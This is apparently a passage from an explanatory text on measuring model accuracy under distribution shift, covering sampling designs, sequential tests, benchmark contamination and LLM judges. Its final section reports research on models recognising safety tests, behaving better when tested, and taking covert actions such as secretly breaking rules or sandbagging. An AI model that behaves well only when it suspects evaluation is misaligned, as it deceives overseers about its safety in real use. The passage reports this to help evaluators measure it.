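No weight can correct for a labelled sample that is not drawn at random from the target. In the earlier example, staff picked images that were easy to retrieve, and 75% came from fixed scanners, compared with 60% at the hospital. ATC overestimated accuracy by 25 points on portable images and underestimated it by about three points on fixed ones. Its average overestimate was therefore eight points at the hospital but only four in the staff's sample. Correcting ATC's estimate with that sample would give an accuracy of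 about 87%, and the classifier would appear to meet the requirement.

### Choosing which cases to label

An evaluator can sample some images more heavily than others if they set the selection probabilities and correct for them. In *stratified sampling*, the simplest way to do this, the evaluator fixes the number of labels for each group, measures accuracy within each, and weights the results by the groups' shares of the target. With 41 fixed and 59 portable images, the standard error of overall accuracy is 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error for portable images falls from 7.5 points to 6.2, because the sample contains 59 of them rather than about 40.

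The gain is larger for rare groups. If children are 3% of the patients, a random sample of 100 images will include about three from children, and the hospital would have to label over 1,300 random images to reach 40. If it has ages on record, it can select 40 images of children directly.

It can't do this for a rare disease, since nobody knows who has the disease until the labels arrive. Han and colleagues' method predicts a set of plausible labels for each case. To include the true label 90% of the time in every class, with 90% confidence that all the guarantees hold, the method needs at least 51 labels per class for ten classes and 73 for a hundred. If a class has fewer labels than that, the method has to include that class in every set. For a class that makes up 1% of cases, getting 51 labels would take about 5,100 random draws.

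*Active testing*, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, propose, chooses cases one at a time:

1. Train a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the labels.
2. For each unlabelled image, compute the loss that the surrogate expects the classifier to incur. For accuracy, this is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong.
3. Draw an image with probability proportional to that expected loss, and label it.
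4. Weight its loss to undo the uneven sampling, retrain the surrogate if that is affordable, and repeat.

If the m-th of M labels goes to an image that had probability q of being drawn from a pool of N, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, this weight is close to 1/(Nq), so an image four times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts about a quarter as much. Without the weights, the test would overstate the classifier's error because it samples hard images more often.

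In Kossen and colleagues' tests, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When a standard network trained on only 250 images was its own surrogate, the model used to select test cases, active testing did worse than random sampling, because a network's own predictions can't identify the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a very different kind of model.

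Most of these figures are for a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. For accuracy, sampling in proportion to expected error can bring no gain. Suppose the surrogate gives only the error rates for the two scanner types, 5% and 35%. Portable images then get 82% of the labels, but each mistake on a fixed image carries seven times the weight of one on a portable image. Chance variation in those few heavily weighted mistakes cancels the benefit, and the standard error stays at 3.8 points. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the error rate gives portable images 64% of the labels and lowers the standard error to 3.3 points. Kossen and colleagues report savings for accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they compare median squared errors, which an occasional bad estimate hardly affects.

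*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) combines predictions with labels for a chosen sample, and also handles cases that arrive over time. It spreads the labelling budget evenly across these cases, so a hospital with 100 labels for 10,000 images would aim to have used 50 by the 5,000th image.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A hospital may want to check the results after every few labels and stop early if the classifier is clearly failing. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checks raise the rate of false alarms above 5%, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential tests*, one family of which works like a bet, avoid this problem.

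The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that accuracy is at least 85%. Each wrong answer from the model multiplies the money by 1.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.88. If accuracy is exactly 85%, the expected multiplier is 1, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it. If accuracy is 75%, the money reaches 20 after roughly 90 labels.

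That number is log(20) divided by the average amount each label adds to the logarithm of the money, or 3.0/0.034. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), whose method also chooses which prompts to label, proves that a test using its kind of bet cannot be nearly sure of detecting a difference with many fewer labels than the corresponding ratio.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, bet on unlabelled cases as well. At each step they fit a model to a new batch of labelled cases, predict the labels of an unlabelled batch, and compute a score that rises with the number of predicted positives. They compute the same score for many datasets simulated under the claim they are testing. They then multiply the money by the real score divided by the average of all the scores, real and simulated.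 If the claim is true, this ratio averages 1 even when the predictions are poor.

The test's extra power requires an assumption that prediction-powered inference does not need. Tenzer and colleagues assume label shift when they test a model's accuracy. In one experiment, a language model judged two other models' answers to maths questions, so for the assumption to hold, the judge had to make the same kinds of error on both models' answers. The test also needs plenty of data that represent the claim being tested, such as a long record of the older model's results.

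In a simulation with 15 labelled cases per step, the true rate was 52% and the claimed rate was 50%. Adding the new bet to a combination of existing tests, including one based on prediction-powered inference, made detection more likely. It helped most when the inputs were only weakly related to the label and there were 30 unlabelled cases per step. With 135 unlabelled cases per step, the gain shrank because a simpler test on the inputs alone became stronger. On Californian census data, with 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled people per step, the new test by itself beat both prediction-powered inference and a standard test on the labels.

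### When the labels arrive late

Some labels arrive late because the outcome takes time to occur or be discovered. A lender learns of a default months after granting the loan, and a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. The evaluator can record a label-free estimate each month and compare it with the measured accuracy once the outcomes are known. If twelve past estimates were off by four points on average and never by more than seven, that record is more relevant evidence about the method than its results on benchmarks, though it covers only the shifts that occurred in those twelve months.

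The first labels to arrive are not a random sample. Six months into a batch of three-year loans, the only known outcomes are early defaults and early repayments. Leest and colleagues left the most recent loans out of their tests for this reason. An evaluator who used the earliest outcomes to correct a label-free estimate would introduce the same bias as the staff did by picking convenient X-rays.

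When accuracy falls, a changed population may require retraining and faulty data a repair, but, as with the streaming service, the inputs alone may not distinguish the two. *Counterfactual model testing*, Leest and colleagues' method, uses records of the data pipeline to identify faults, then reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known labels:

1. Find the fault in the records, for example that age is missing for 60% of current users.
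2. Delete age from a random 60% of the older cases, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the older cases to match current users on variables that the fault did not affect, such as country.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their labels.

Rerunning the test without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much repairing that fault would help. The table shows average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. The first row covers the twelve tasks of TableShift, a tabular-data benchmark.

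| Task | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Reproduce population change only | Reproduce fault only | Reproduce both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 4.50 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes gave the smallest error in each row, but not for every measure. For the F1-score on loan defaults, assuming no change gave the smallest error. The researchers simulated the faults and assumed that the pipeline records identified them correctly, which favours their method. With four faults at once, the errors grew as the method identified fewer of them.

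In week 6 of a twelve-week example from the streaming service, the method correctly identified that fixing a wrong mapping of payment types would help more than repairing a failed table. The failed table affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of cancellations. The simulated faults had not caused the fall, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what did. The service would have discovered the fall only when the outcomes arrived 37 days later.

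### How many labels would expose a ten-point error?

Suppose a label-free method estimates 93% accuracy for a classifier whose true accuracy is 83%. With about 55 random labels, the 95% interval extends ten points either way, so it would exclude 93% about half the time. Roughly 110 labels raise that chance to 80%, and 150 raise it to 90%. If adding predictions for unlabelled examples halves the variance, 55 and 75 labels are enough to reach the same chances. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning such studies.

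These figures use a normal approximation and the variance at 83% accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any accuracy, guarantees that 185 random labels are enough to estimate accuracy to within ten points with 95% confidence. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the same general rule, that the number of labels needed grows with 1/α², where α is the tolerated error. It also proves that some labels are necessary however many unlabelled cases the evaluator has.

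Smaller errors take many more labels to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point error takes about 440 labels, and telling 83% from the required 85% takes about 2,800. An error confined to one group is also easy to miss. If the estimate is ten points too high on portable images and correct on the rest, it is only four points too high overall. Detecting that error takes about 690 labels from a random sample of all images, but only about 180 if the hospital labels just the portable ones.

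## What changes when the training data are unknown, as with large language models?

The methods so far assume that the evaluator knows what data a model was trained on. Outsiders usually don't know this for a large language model, which learns to predict text from much of the public internet. Developers first *pretrain* the model on this general collection, then *fine-tune* it on smaller sets for particular purposes. A test can be very different from the fine-tuning data and still appear in the pretraining data, along with its answers.

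The same can happen to the X-ray classifier in the scanner example. Suppose it started as a network pretrained on web images, and the new hospital had once posted 400 X-rays online with their diagnoses. The hospital would still be out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but the classifier's accuracy on those 400 images might be a poor guide to its accuracy on the hospital's next 400 patients. Yu and colleagues point out in their survey that any drop in accuracy then reflects the shift from the training and pretraining data combined. An evaluator who can't inspect the pretraining data can't tell how large that shift is.

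### How much of a score comes from pretraining?

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem on image benchmarks like those in DomainBed. The researchers adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs to the source domains in two ways. *Linear probing* keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, while *full fine-tuning* adjusts every layer. With fine-tuning, the network learns more from the source domains, so it should do better on the target if training on those domains is what prepares it.

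The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven targets from the OfficeHome and PACS benchmarks. The distance is the Fréchet distance between each target's images and ImageNet's.

| Target | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, everyday photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
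| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing was the most accurate method on the three targets closest to ImageNet, but it was far less accurate than the best method on the three furthest from it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the closest targets comes mostly from pretraining. If so, a training method could look robust just because it preserves the pretrained features.

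They recommend comparing training methods on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. With one kind of label-free pretraining, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%, which they take as a sign of less leakage. But the gap may arise because features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to use. With another kind of label-free pretraining, linear probing scored 7.5%, more likely because the features were unsuitable than because there was no leakage.

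Training from scratch removes the leakage and is a sensible way to compare training methods, but many of the benchmarks are too small for it, and developers seldom deploy networks trained this way. An evaluator assessing a finished model can't remove its pretraining and has to change the test instead.

### Copies of test images, or images in the same style?

CLIP, which learns from captioned web images, does well on several test sets that are hard for networks trained on ImageNet, including ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of these drawings in LAION-400M, an open collection used to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training images. CLIP correctly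 classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those without a similar image.

Familiar objects may be both easier to recognise and more common online, so this difference doesn't prove that the duplicates helped. To test whether they did, the researchers retrained CLIP without them. They took about 200 million images from LAION, added ImageNet's training images, and removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any image in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

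However, this pruning left many other drawings in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call this *domain contamination*, meaning that the training data include the test's style but not its images. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. Renditions made up 7.9% of the training images before pruning and at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images, after pruning against six test sets, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

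They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that their classifier had identified as natural, and it did much worse on renditions. The two studies suggest that CLIP does well on sketches because it was trained on many other sketches, and not mainly because its training data included the test images. This is encouraging for a buyer who wants to classify sketches, but it gives no reason to expect similar success on a style that is rare online, such as the output of a new medical scanner.

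Both studies needed access to the training images and the means to retrain the model, and an outsider evaluating a commercial language model has neither.

### A coding test that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of language models with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. The original problems and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

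OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining problems were too hard or faulty, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

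Faulty tests lower a model's score and exposure to the answers raises it, so neither can be detected from the score alone. The two can also interact. If a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, a model that has seen the original fix may pass where a more capable model that hasn't seen it fails. If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty problems without having seen the fix, a score above 84% would be evidence of exposure. But some of the faulty tests may accept certain correct solutions, so 84% is probably not a strict limit for models that haven't seen the fixes.

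### What do private, recent and altered tests establish?

Evaluators have three main substitutes for a public test whose answers a model may have learned.

*Private tests* keep the questions and answers off the internet, so a good score is unlikely to come from memorised answers while the questions stay private. But running a commercial model on the test usually means sending the questions to its developer, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them. Secrecy also makes errors in the test harder for outsiders to find, and the SWE-bench audit shows that a respected test can contain many errors.

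*Recent tests* use tasks written after the model's training data were collected. Anyone can check the dates, and the tasks can be public. The protection lasts only until the next model is trained, and it can fail earlier if the developer fine-tunes on newer data or the model can search the web. For example, networks trained on ImageNet did far worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that researchers took specially for testing, but Yu and colleagues warn that later web collections may include its images or similar ones.

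Neither approach makes the *kind* of task new. A maths problem written yesterday may need the same method as thousands of older ones, just as CLIP could recognise new sketches after training on old ones. These tests show that a model can do more than repeat stored answers, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

A lower score on new tasks is also ambiguous, because the new tasks may be harder. As with ImageNetV2, comparing older and newer models can help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure to the old tasks. For example, a current model might score 80% on a public test and 70% on a new one, while a model trained before either test existed scores 60% and 54%. The older model can't have been trained on the answers to either test, so its six-point drop suggests that the new test is harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same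 amount, the other four points of the current model's drop may be due to exposure.

*Altered tests* change a known task so that a model that understands it should still succeed, but one that relies on a suspected shortcut should fail. For example, changing the numbers in a maths problem makes a memorised answer wrong. If the altered task is no harder, a drop in accuracy shows that the model depended on what changed. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still depend on something the evaluator didn't change.

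Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in models that answer questions about images. They could not search the training data, which are unknown, so they started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers identified 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

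Some of these cases may be due to chance. A model that is right on 70% of images of both types would show a gap of at least 30 points about 11% of the time. With three such models making independent mistakes, at least one would show such a gap about 30% of the time. The same images were used to select the cases and to score the models, which exaggerates the weakness of the three models involved in the selection.

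OpenAI's o3, which was not one of those three, answered 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources correctly, but only 50% of those with generated misleading images and 29% of those with the original misleading photographs. Random guessing would have scored 41%. The ordinary questions used different images, so the gap between 85% and 50% doesn't measure the effect of the misleading features alone. All 15 models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Fine-tuning one model on similar generated images raised its accuracy on unseen types of misleading feature from 35% to 78%, though its overall performance fell.

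### Forecasting success from the spread of predictions

An evaluator with unlabelled cases can still look for signs of success in a language model's answers. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested several such signs in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using tables of data about people, flights, cars and other subjects. They turned each row into text and asked the model a question with two possible answers, such as whether the person has diabetes. The predictions were *zero-shot*, meaning the model had no labelled examples of the task.

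The most informative sign was the standard deviation of the model's predicted probabilities across rows. If a model gives nearly everyone a probability of 0.5, it has probably found little in the data to tell people apart. Across 31 datasets, this spread explained 60.5% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Predicting AUC from the spread therefore gives a typical error about 37% smaller for GPT-4o and 15% smaller for Llama than always predicting the average AUC.

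The researchers then added 285 tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks with a spread of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 on all tasks.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose two of four patients have diabetes. A model that gives those two a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.1 has an AUC of 1. If it reverses these probabilities, its AUC is 0, but the spread is 0.4 in both cases. The method works only if models with a wide spread usually give higher probabilities to people who have the condition. Concept shift could make this untrue without changing the spread.

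Other signs were less reliable. A model's rating of its own ability, based on a description of the task, was somewhat informative for GPT-4o but uninformative for the smaller models. For every model, success at predicting other columns of the same table was a poor guide to success on a new one. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between tasks on the same data. A language model that predicts readmission well from a hospital's records may therefore not predict diabetes well from the same records.

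Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to decide which tasks are worth developing further, not to replace labels in important applications. They acknowledge that the public datasets may have been in the models' training data, so the relationship may differ on private records.

### Asking the same question in two ways

Another sign of accuracy is whether a model gives the same answer when it solves a problem in one step and in several. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested this on questions that combine two facts. One example asks whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to:

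1. Ask the question directly. The model answered "Clark Gable", who was her co-star.
2. Ask who the female star was. It answered "Vivien Leigh".
3. Ask whom Vivien Leigh was married to. It named her two husbands.
4. Compare the answers from steps 1 and 3. They disagree, which suggests that the direct answer may be wrong.

A dataset's consistency score is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. To convert this score into an accuracy, Bottman and colleagues fitted a line relating consistency to accuracy for eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. They did this for each of the twelve models on each of four datasets, and the 48 predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. A common alternative, which measures how often a model repeats its answer when sampled ten times, was off by 4.6 points.

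The largest error was 13.1 points, on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. A model can also be consistently wrong. Asked which place gets the most rain in the state where a certain school is, one model answered "Coastal mountains" both ways, but the expected answer was "the Coast Range". In such cases, a stricter or more lenient scoring rule would change the measured accuracy without changing the model.

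These predictions are only loosely label-free, because the line requires the accuracies of eleven other models on the same questions. Anyone with the correct answers needed to calculate those accuracies could score the twelfth model directly. The method would save labels if the evaluator had only the other models' published scores, or if a line fitted on one dataset also worked on another. The 48 predictions don't test the second possibility, because each used a line fitted on the same dataset, so an evaluator can't assume a three-point error on a new kind of question.

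### How many labels can a model judge save?

Many evaluators use another language model to judge whether answers are correct. A judge is much cheaper than an expert, but it may favour answers like its own or share the evaluated model's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference can correct the resulting bias with a few expert labels. However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

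For example, suppose the model and the judge answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. Each is right on 83, and they are never wrong together. Then both are right on 66 questions, and each alone is right on 17. They disagree on 34 questions, but the model is wrong on only half of these. The judge's disagreement is therefore a weak sign of an error, even in this best case.

The number of labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model's true correctness. With unlimited unlabelled questions, the evaluator needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as without the judge. In this example ρ² is 0.40, so detecting a five-point error would take about 265 labels instead of the earlier 440. If the model and the judge shared ten of their 17 mistakes, ρ² would be 0.13 and the evaluator would need about 385 labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the reduction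 in labels was smaller than the theoretical maximum.

The limit applies to the most capable models, for which no better judge may exist, but not when the judge is more accurate than the model, for example when a large model grades a small one. Adding judges of similar ability would not help much if they had learned the same errors from similar web text.

### Are there internal measures for language models?

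No internal measure seems to have been shown to predict a large language model's performance on out-of-distribution tasks. The survey by Yu and colleagues discusses pretrained models separately from robustness, stability, invariance and flatness, and reports no test of these properties on large language models. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since flatness was almost unrelated to error on shifted sentences in Andriushchenko and colleagues' test of 50 small fine-tuned language models.

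Unknown training data also make the measures harder to apply. Invariance requires data divided into environments, and flatness requires the model's weights and its loss on the training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Worst-case subpopulation performance and stability are more practical, because the evaluator can calculate them from any labelled reference sample. For example, a company could label a sample of its current customers' questions and calculate how much the mix of topics would have to change before accuracy became unacceptable. This would measure how well the model tolerates changes from current use, however different the training data were.

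### Are safety tests a sample of real use?

Safety tests for language models often use artificial situations, such as an opportunity to deceive a supervisor, because real ones are rare or dangerous. This creates a distribution shift between testing and use. If a model can distinguish these situations from real ones and behaves better when it does, its test results will overstate its safety in use.

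For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of cases that it takes for tests and 6% of other cases. If it recognises 80% of test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%.

If the model misclassifies only 5% of real cases as tests, the rate in use will be almost 6%. More test cases of the same kind would not close this gap. An evaluator could reweight the results if they knew which cases the model had recognised as tests, but a model's written reasoning does not always show this.

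In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from those from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked, but not that recognising a test changes their behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be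 in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so it may explain part of the improvement.

A later experiment on another developer's model supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This shows that a good test result can depend partly on the model recognising the test. It doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because suppressing these signals may also disturb other parts of the model.

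Developers have responded by building tests from real conversations. OpenAI described one method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). The evaluator takes past conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the replacement for misbehaviour. Because the users' messages are real, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the sample reflects what people ask.

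Such a sample can still differ from future use. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and people may give a more capable model different tasks. Tests of this kind are also weak evidence about rare events. If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 300 serious failures a day. Dangerous situations that rarely or never occur in the records therefore still require artificial tests, even though the model may recognise that it is being tested.
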